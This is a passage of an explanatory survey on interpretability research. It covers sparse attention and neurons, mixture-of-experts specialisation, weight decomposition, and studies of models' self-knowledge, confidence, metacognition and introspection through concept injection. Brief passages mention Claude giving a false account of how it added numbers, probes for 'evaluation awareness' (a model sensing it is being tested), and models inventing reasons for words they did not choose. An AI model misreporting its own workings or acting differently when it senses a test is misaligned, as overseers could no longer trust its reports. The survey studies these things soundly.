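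Sparse attention also helps with attribution graphs, which normally do not show why a head attends to a particular token. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" latents on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what directed the heads' attention. Latents for "opposite" and "large" made the word "large" attract attention, and latents for bracketed text at the end of the prompt directed the heads to it. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

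All of this describes the fine-tuned model. Its predictions are close to the original's, partly because training rewarded it for matching them, but it may reach them differently. The simpler circuits would benefit anyone who used the sparse model in place of the original, but using them to explain the original would still require showing that both models work the same way.

### Fewer active neurons

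SoLU, an activation function Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to make neurons readable by design. It multiplies each neuron's input by that input's softmax value across the layer, so strong inputs suppress weak ones. For example, inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that SoLU gave more neurons a single meaning, but lists "smuggling" through layer normalisation as SoLU's main limitation. The normalisation after SoLU rescales the activations, so when all of them are weak, it makes them larger again. The model can then store overlapping features in weak activations, and someone who looks only at strong activations will miss those features.

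Later work showed that models can work with very few active neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with ReLU neurons and an L1 penalty on the activations in the feedforward (MLP) layers. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per layer, an average of 911 neurons were active without the penalty and fewer than 30 with the recommended penalty, which left more than 99% of the activations at zero. The loss rose by less than 2%, and average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty.

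The researchers aimed to improve efficiency. With software written for sparse activations, a model with 2 billion parameters processed text 20.5% faster. They examined readability only by counting how many neurons were active for different tokens. Fragments of web links such as "doi" and "nih" activated the fewest, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more. These counts show which tokens activate more neurons, but not what any neuron represents.

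Sparse activations do not force a neuron to have one meaning, as Bricken and colleagues found when they allowed only a few neurons to be active at a time. Many models have sparse activations even without a sparsity penalty. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on saving memory, reports that 82% of feedforward activations were zero in a small transformer and 93% in the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H, both of which use a squared ReLU.

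### Whether experts have single meanings

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token x, a router scores the experts, and the layer runs only those with the highest scores:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for experts the router did not choose. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6%. Developers choose this design to save computation, so any gain in readability is an added benefit.

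An expert that processes only some kinds of text has fewer features to store and less need for superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) tested this in toy models with 100 features and ten experts. Experts that stored more features cleanly were generally less active on arbitrary inputs, but much more active when their own features were present.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, they trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons. Single-neuron probes were often almost perfect in mixture-of-experts models and much worse in ordinary ones. The gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models that used a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared between OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, and OLMo-7B, which uses 7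 billion.

The comparison favours the experts in two ways. Each expert was probed only on tokens the router sent to it, so a neuron that responds to both closing brackets and French verbs would look like a clean bracket detector if its expert never received French. The researchers also reported the best expert in the best layer, which gives a model with many experts more chances to contain a good detector. The first advantage is partly real, because the router also filters tokens this way when the model runs, but the meaning then depends on both the router and the neuron.

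Herbst and colleagues also applied the usual labelling procedure to whole experts, using the 20 passages that produced each expert's largest outputs. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert closes LaTeX environments, and another responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

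As a further test, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts on which an expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually the largest contributor to the word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The researchers do not claim that experts have only one meaning and recommend treating the labels as tentative.

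Later work supports that caution. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that each expert typically covers several unrelated "micro-domains". An expert might handle both chemical suffixes and chess notation, even if its 20 strongest passages are all about chemistry. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing follows the geometry of activations, so tokens with similar activations go to similar experts whether or not a person would put them in the same subject.

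Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found that specialisation is clearer in groups of neurons that cut across experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each domain, such as medicine, mathematics or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

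Neurons that were important for only one domain were concentrated in some experts, and the router tended to select those experts more often on text from that domain. The same experts also served other domains, so an expert can be used more for one subject without being limited to it. The neuron groups don't each have a single meaning either. Samples with similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons when one used multiple-choice questions and the other text generation, so a group labelled "medicine" may partly reflect the format of the test.

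Routers are not ordinarily designed for readability, but *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes one that favours experts with more interpretable activations.

### Splitting weights into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. Each piece is meant to be simple, and only a few should matter on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It required too much compute for language models and was very sensitive to its settings.

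Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and more stable. Their version, SPD, also recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately and avoided shrinking the weights it learned. The 2026 successor, VPD, adds the adversarial ablations described in the previous section. SPD and VPD write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

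Each piece reads one direction v from the input and writes one direction u to the output, and Δ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the pieces. If v is (1, −1) and u is (2, 0), the input (3, 1) gives a reading of 2, so the piece adds (4, 0) to the output. The input (1, 1) gives a reading of 0, so removing the piece doesn't change the output. A matrix can be split into more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

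In VPD's decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but without Δ, 2.84 when the researchers randomly weakened unimportant pieces, and 2.94 when they kept only pieces with an importance above zero. The original model reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces marked as unimportant still contribute a good deal.

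Bushnaq and colleagues tested readability by asking a language model to find the one text in a set that did not activate a piece. When they ignored pieces with very low importance, VPD's scores were similar to those of ordinary transcoders. VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. But some pieces had two unrelated functions, one for positive readings and one for negative readings.

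The pieces can also describe attention behaviour shared by several heads. In one layer, several heads attend to the previous token, and a single pair of pieces spread over those heads accounts for much of this behaviour. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Counting heads, as in the sparse-attention experiments, could therefore overstate the number of separate mechanisms.

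### Sparse Weight Decomposition

VPD's pieces can read from and write to every dimension. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, from August 2026, instead approximates a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that are mostly zero:

W ≈ AB

For inputs h recorded from the model, the method minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

while limiting the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit. Suppose the column has only two nonzero entries, 1 in the first position and −0.5 in the fourth, and the row has only one, a 2 in the third position. On the input (2, 1, 0, 3), the unit reads 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and adds 1 to the third output. Researchers can then rank and ablate units as they would transcoder latents.

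For one matrix in GPT-2, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while the alternatives needed about a million. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices was harder because the errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of about 21 million.

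This saving depends on having a trained GPT-2 to start from. The comparison also used mild weight sparsity, with about 68% of the weights set to zero, compared with about 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The further training rewarded correct predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the finished model may have diverged from the one it was meant to explain.

On four tasks, including choosing the right pronoun, circuits made of these units had fewer connections than circuits made of transcoder latents or VPD-style pieces with the same prediction loss. As a control, the researchers factored the matrix exactly into units with dense connections, and circuits made of those units also had more connections. This was almost inevitable, because even one dense unit in this GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 connections, to 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs.

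There is much less evidence that the units are readable. The researchers examined six high-ranking units from a task in which GPT-2 has to produce a number larger than one it has seen, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. A unit with few connections can still be hard to interpret, because it connects GPT-2's own neurons and residual-stream entries, which are also hard to interpret. The factorisation is not unique, so different data or a different starting point could produce different units.

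### How sparse dense models already are

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked in July 2026 whether ordinary neurons already depend on only a few earlier components. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from earlier neurons and attention outputs. The researchers scored each contribution by how much it varies:

relevance = (overlap between output and input directions)² × variance of the component's activation

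A component with an overlap of 0.5 and a variance of 4 has a relevance of 1. A component with an overlap of 0.1 and a variance of 25 has a relevance of only 0.25, even though it varies more. For each neuron, the researchers kept the most relevant components and replaced the others' contributions with their averages.

In GPT-2 models of four sizes and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 5% of the earlier components was enough in most layers to predict whether a neuron would be active, with an AUC above 0.9. Keeping 10% or more gave consistently strong correlations with the neurons' actual inputs. For each neuron, the researchers kept the same components for every text.

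Errors grew when the researchers applied the selections in every layer at once. Predictions changed little at moderate sparsity, but when the share of components kept fell below a threshold, choosing them separately for each neuron was no longer better than keeping those that varied most. The threshold was between 5% and 10% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% for the larger ones, and between 15% and 25% for Qwen. The tests show that the selected components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. The largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters.

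The finding weakens one reason for training sparse models, since many connections in a dense model seem to matter little. The dense model still isn't readable, because a neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has more than 42,000 earlier components, and 5% of those is over 2,000, compared with a few dozen connections in OpenAI's sparse models.

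## How models represent their own knowledge and states

A model's activations can contain information about the model itself, such as whether it knows the answer to a question. Asking the model is an unreliable way to get this information. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it did addition. Researchers therefore look for the information in the activations or infer it from the model's behavior.

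Finding such a variable doesn't show that the model monitors itself. For example, a latent that activates on names common in the training text would predict which people the model can answer questions about, so it would carry information about the model's knowledge. But the model could compute it from the name alone, without accessing what it has stored about the person. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reserve the term introspection for a second-order process, a computation whose input represents another computation in the same model. They point out that nobody calls it introspection when a model reads its own representation of sentiment to label a film review as positive.

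### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

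They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name. A latent's score is the share of known entities on which it is active minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse for latents that detect unknown entities. A latent active on 90% of known songs and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8 for songs. To find latents that work across all four types of entity, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score among the four. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" latent is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", while the top "unknown" latent is active on invented names such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

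These latents came from the base version of Gemma, but they also affect how the chat version handles questions it can't answer. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate to almost 100%. Adding the "known" direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented facts about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. The added vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation, so the model may behave differently at normal strengths. A better test was to remove the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model then refused much less often, which suggests that it uses this direction even without steering. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

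The latents also influence recall. Some attention heads move facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction to a known name reduced that attention, and adding the "known" direction to an unknown name increased it. The latents had much less influence on what the model reported about its knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted this only slightly.

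Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how recognising a name leads to an answer. In a chat, "cannot answer" latents are active by default. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name was unfamiliar, so nothing suppressed these latents and Claude apologised for not knowing. When they asked about Michael Jordan, latents for Jordan activated more general ones for familiar entities and known answers. Those suppressed the "cannot answer" latents, and Claude replied "Basketball". Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport. But activating the latents for unknown names was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, so the graphs probably show only part of the mechanism.

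This circuit can fail because a familiar name doesn't guarantee a known answer. When researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer latents were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse to answer. These latents seem to track how familiar the name is more than whether Claude has retrieved the fact.

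Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a latent that predicts mistakes on questions the model does answer. The best one in a chat version of Gemma predicted whether an answer would be right with an AUC of 0.73, before the model had written any of it. In ordinary text, the same latent fires on passages about causes still under investigation and undisclosed medical conditions, so it responds to missing information of any kind, not only to gaps in the model's own knowledge.

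### Confidence in an answer

A model can also rate its confidence after it has answered. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates when the model computes this rating. The prompt for Gemma 3 27B contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Tokens receive no information from later tokens, so any confidence signal at the line break must arise before the model reads the request.

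Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the last token of the prompt, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it later. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the line break's activation from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed, and it fell by more than when the copied activation came from another highly rated question.

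The activation at the line break explained 38% of the variation in the ratings, while six measures based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer together explained only 10%. This suggests that the signal contains more than those probabilities. Steering just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing the answer. However, the ratings were no better than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

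A separate evaluation comes closer to self-monitoring than recognising a name does, but it may assess the text rather than the model itself. The activation at the line break depends only on the tokens before it, so it would be the same if a person had typed that answer into the same prompt. The rating also depends on more than the line break. In a test with a shorter prompt, blocking the last token's attention to the line break changed at most about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control token.

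Confidence also affects whether models answer or abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how steering a model's activations changed how often it abstained. The paper attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

### The Delegate Game

Outside researchers can't read the activations of most commercial models, but they can test whether the models act on their confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted experiments in which animals may skip a trial if they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on some practice questions. It then either answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. Ackerman tested the model on the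 same questions beforehand to see which ones it could answer.

A model could do fairly well by handing over any question that looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for question features such as topic and length and, where possible, for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. It reached almost 0.5 when Ackerman replaced correctness with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers. Entropy is the fairer measure of whether a model uses its confidence, because a model can use its confidence well and still make bad decisions if that confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

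The features that make a question look hard were often at least as good as the model's own uncertainty at predicting whether it would hand the question over, and some of them were misleading. Several models tended to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a team score higher than the better player would have got alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Newer models generally used their confidence more, but the newest in the study date from August 2025.

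Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. Models also change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman subtracted the changes they made when told only that the answer had been lost. After this correction, even the best models changed about half as many answers as they should have. Ackerman could not attribute the success of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on either multiple-choice set to another strategy, such as deliberately picking an implausible option. No other model passed on both sets.

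### Six states and their probes

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, looked for six internal states, including evaluation awareness, meaning whether the model treats a prompt as a test. For each state, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different introductions. They then trained a probe at every layer to identify which version the model had been given from the activation at the prompt's last token. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer for two of the five models. Guessing would score 0.50.

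| State | One introduction | The other introduction | Qwen3-14B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will get a score | A friend is asking casually | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is an expert | The model is small and often wrong | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Perceived risk | Errors could be dangerous | It is only practice | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Computational effort | Give just the answer | Show all the reasoning | 0.88 | 0.86 |
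| Audience expertise | Explain it to a researcher | Explain it to a small child | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Intentionality | Be precise and factual | Explore the topic freely | 0.85 | 0.71 |

In the Qwen3 family, average accuracy rose from 0.63 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.85 at 14 billion and about 1.00 at both 30 billion and 235 billion. High accuracy is unsurprising because the introductions state the difference in words. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the first layer's output was enough to identify the effort instructions perfectly. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising a request for a short answer, whether or not the model has an internal state that controls effort. Similarly, results from introductions that announce a test can't show whether the model would recognise an unannounced one.

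Li and colleagues also argue that the six states are independent, since no two probe directions have a cosine similarity above 0.25. But in a space with so many dimensions, even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The similarities were also tiny in the smallest model, where some of the probes were no more accurate than chance.

The researchers tested whether the probes would work on other material by training them on mathematics and multiple-choice questions and then applying them to short factual questions. Average accuracy was 0.68, 0.94, 0.80 and 0.75 for the Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, but only 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout. Some probes also failed in the large Qwen3 models, with accuracy falling from 1.00 to 0.50 for perceived risk in the 30-billion-parameter model and for intentionality in the 235-billion-parameter one. Probes that did transfer may still have relied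 on wording, because the new questions came with the same introductions.

The results for Llama-4-Scout and the largest Qwen3 model also seem to rest on very few prompts. Their probe accuracies are all multiples of one seventh and their transfer accuracies are all multiples of one quarter, as if the researchers had tested each probe on seven prompts and then on four. Random guessing would get at least five out of seven (0.71) right 23% of the time. Llama's scores of 0.71 come from the best of its 48 layers, so they could easily be luck. Its failure to transfer is just as uncertain.

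Steering along the probes' directions gave mixed results. The tests on the 14- and 30-billion-parameter models used only 16 mathematics questions. The 14-billion model answered four correctly when the researchers subtracted the high-capability direction and seven when they added it, but the same change lowered the 30-billion model's score from 14 to 13. Steering the 30-billion model towards short answers cut their length by 28% and raised its score from 13 to 14. Steering towards evaluation awareness made both models write less formally, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The audience direction had almost no effect in four of the five models. As with the sentiment directions in Pythia, a probe that detects a property well may not give a good direction for changing it.

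### Neurofeedback

Li and colleagues' prompts tell the model what state it is supposed to be in. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, instead asked models to predict their own activations from examples. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where people watch a live score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. With a language model, the experiment has five steps:

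1. The model reads a sentence, and the researchers average its activations at one layer over the sentence's tokens.
2. They project the average onto a chosen direction, which gives a single score.
3. They turn the score into a label, usually 0 or 1, depending on whether it is low or high.
4. They repeat this for many sentences and show the model the sentences with their labels.
5. They give the model a new sentence and ask for its label.

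Suppose a sentence has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 1). The average is (2, 1), and projecting it onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If the cut-off is 1.5, the label is 1. The prompt doesn't describe the direction, so the model has to infer from the examples what sentences with the same label have in common.

The sentences describe everyday behaviour, some of it immoral. Ji-An and colleagues took one meaningful direction from a probe that separates moral from immoral sentences. Their other directions were principal components, ranked by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. Most of these components have no obvious meaning.

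Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels more accurately as it saw more examples. It did best on the moral direction, where its accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Among the principal components, it did better on those that account for more variation. Its predictions were still much less accurate than its activations would in theory allow. Ji-An and colleagues infer that the model can monitor a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than its activations have.

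They also tested control by asking the model to write a new sentence that produces a given label. They measured success by the gap between the two labels' average scores, divided by the typical spread within each label. The gap was again largest for the moral direction, and larger for high-variance components than for low-variance ones. But control was imprecise. Prompts aimed at one of the high-variance components usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

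### What the sentence already reveals

A model could pass this test without consulting its activations. If sentences about cruelty are labeled 1 and sentences about kindness are labeled 0, the model can learn the pattern from the sentences, as it would in any classification task. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The probe still defines a direction along which each sentence has a score, but the score is now unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy dropped close to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

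The reason is that a sentence's moral content can share information with its label. If the labels 0 and 1 are equally common, each carries one bit of information. If moral content predicts the label 90% of the time, the two share about 0.53 bits. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on the moral content can add information about the label. A predictor that uses only moral content can therefore reach 90% accuracy but no more, so a score of 90% or less is no evidence that a model uses anything else. Shuffling cuts the shared information to about zero, so moral content no longer helps, but a model that could read its own activations along the new direction would still succeed.

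Shuffling removes only the information about the label that a predictor could get from the sentence without repeating the model's own computation. In the strict mathematical sense, the sentence still determines the label after shuffling, because the sentence and the model's fixed weights together determine the activations.

For the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the average of each sentence's token embeddings. With the same number of examples, this probe generally predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The embeddings reflect the words in the sentence but nothing computed by the layers, so predicting these labels doesn't require access to the layers' activations. The control results have a similar explanation. A model that has learned to associate the label 1 with cruelty can write a cruel sentence when prompted for a 1, and its activations will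 change accordingly.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as a wrong capital for France. The models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their activations favoured the original answer. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a probe given only the embeddings of "France" and the false answer was right 57% of the time.

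The shuffled test may be too hard to show whether models can monitor anything. A direction fitted to random labels probably accounts for little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models do worse on such directions. Concept injection avoids the problem of shared information by changing the activations but not the text, although Singh and colleagues' three-way test casts doubt on the evidence from concept injection too.

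## Whether a model notices changes to its own activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) introduced concept injection. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, altered their activations on some trials, and asked whether they detected an injected thought.

### Injecting a concept

To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. Adding this vector v to the residual stream changes an activation h to

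h′ = h + αv

where α is the injection strength. Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the model's answer.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, measure the results with four rates:

- the detection rate, the share of injected trials on which the model says it detects something;
- the false positive rate, the share of trials without an injection on which it says so;
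- the introspection rate, the share of injected trials on which it claims detection and also names the concept;
- the forced identification rate, the share of injected trials on which it names the concept after researchers have started its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

Detection is harder to explain than identification. Adding a vector for "bread" to a model's activations makes the model more likely to write "bread", so once it has begun to describe a thought, it may name the right concept without having noticed anything. The vector has no such obvious connection with the word "yes", which the model writes when it reports detecting a thought.

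Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. When he injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 immediately reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the model may have made up such details.

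Lindsey used two controls to test simpler explanations. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the model did not say "yes" more often. The model might also have claimed detection only because doing so gave it a chance to mention the concept, so he invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

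The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

### Past intentions and deliberate control

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier activations without being asked to introspect. He asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it.

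Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect, so the model's answer seems to depend partly on what it was representing just before the word. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts was not effective here, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations on the sentence resembled the vector for "aquariums" more than when he told them not to think about aquariums. Even when he told them not to, their activations resembled that vector more than the vectors for other, unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling them to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the resemblance faded by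 the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what they wrote.

This is weaker evidence of introspection, because attention could carry the word "aquariums" forward from the instruction, and carry it more strongly when the instruction marks the word as important. Lindsey accepts that a model could control its activations this way without being aware of them.

### When the ability appears in training

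Macar and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At the best setting, the model detected about 39% of injections with no false positives. Some concepts were much easier to detect than others; the model detected "trees" 97% of the time but never detected "monuments".

The base version of Gemma could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of those without.

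To find out when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a copy of the model from each stage of training. After supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo's detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the detection rate was 9.8 points above the false positive rate, which had fallen almost to zero.

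Learning to detect these changes seems to depend on comparing good and bad answers during training. Macar and colleagues further trained the supervised version of OLMo on 5,000 preference pairs. After standard DPO, the model's detection rate was 14.4 points above its false positive rate. The detection rate was 13.5 points below the false positive rate when the model was trained only to imitate the preferred answers, and 21.8 points below when the preferences were reversed. No particular subject in the training data was necessary, so the model probably did not learn the ability from examples of introspection.

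Post-training also hides some of the ability by default, so these detection rates understate what the models can do.

### More than one direction

Macar and colleagues tested whether some concept vectors just happen to point in a direction that makes Gemma say "yes". They injected the difference between two concept vectors, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If detection depended on passing a threshold along a single direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, because if A − B has a component of 3 along that direction, B − A has a component of −3. But both differences triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it detected badly.

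The researchers also split each concept vector into the part along the direction between the average well-detected concept and the average badly detected one, and the remainder. Gemma detected the well-detected concepts 66.1% of the time. Swapping in the first part from a badly detected concept lowered this to 39.0%, and swapping in the remainder instead lowered it to 44.4%. A single direction therefore explains much, but far from all, of the difference between concepts.

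### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. They call the 200 transcoder latents that most strongly promote the answer "No" gate features. Their account of how the model detects an injection has four steps:

1. When nothing unusual is happening, the gates are active and the model answers "No".
2. An injected vector activates other latents, called evidence carriers, mostly in the layers just after the injection. The stronger the injection, the more active they become.
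3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which are in later layers.
4. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "Yes".

A made-up example shows how this circuit can detect changes in opposite directions. Suppose a gate has a resting value of 6, and one carrier responds to positive changes along some direction and another to negative ones. Whichever one responds subtracts twice the size of the change from the gate. A change of +3 or −3 then reduces the gate to zero, while a change of +1 or −1 leaves it at 4, still promoting "No". The most important gate in Gemma follows this pattern. It is most active without an injection and less active under strong injections in either direction. The pattern is much weaker in the base model.

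When the researchers reset the gates to their values without an injection, Gemma's detection rate on injected trials fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into ordinary ones made Gemma claim to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Ablating the 200 latents that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. Gemma therefore seems to report an injection mainly because something has suppressed its usual "No" answer.

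The evidence carriers are harder to identify. Some are obviously related to the concept, such as a latent for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections. Ablating all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and ablating the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly, so nobody could list everything that contributes to a detection.

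This account relies on transcoders, whose latents may not match the units the model uses. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads instead. They gave three models a text with ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one token, and asked for that token's label or "none". Average accuracy was 44% to 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best. Injecting random vectors of the same length did not work.

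They found 32 heads in the middle layers of each model that affect whether it reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that affect which position it reports. When they combined the middle-layer heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the middle-layer heads' position on 3% to 5%.

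Zou and colleagues also call their middle-layer heads gates, but the two studies may describe different mechanisms. Macar and colleagues found that ablating whole attention layers barely affected detection. Reporting a position requires moving information between tokens, which attention does, so attention may matter more in that task than in detection.

### Whether injection only blurs the answer

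A less interesting explanation, proposed in the online post *Introspection or entropy?*, is that injection makes a model less sure of every answer. In this account, the injected vector shrinks the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", so a model that would normally say "no" sometimes says "yes". The vector is still active and then makes the model name the concept.

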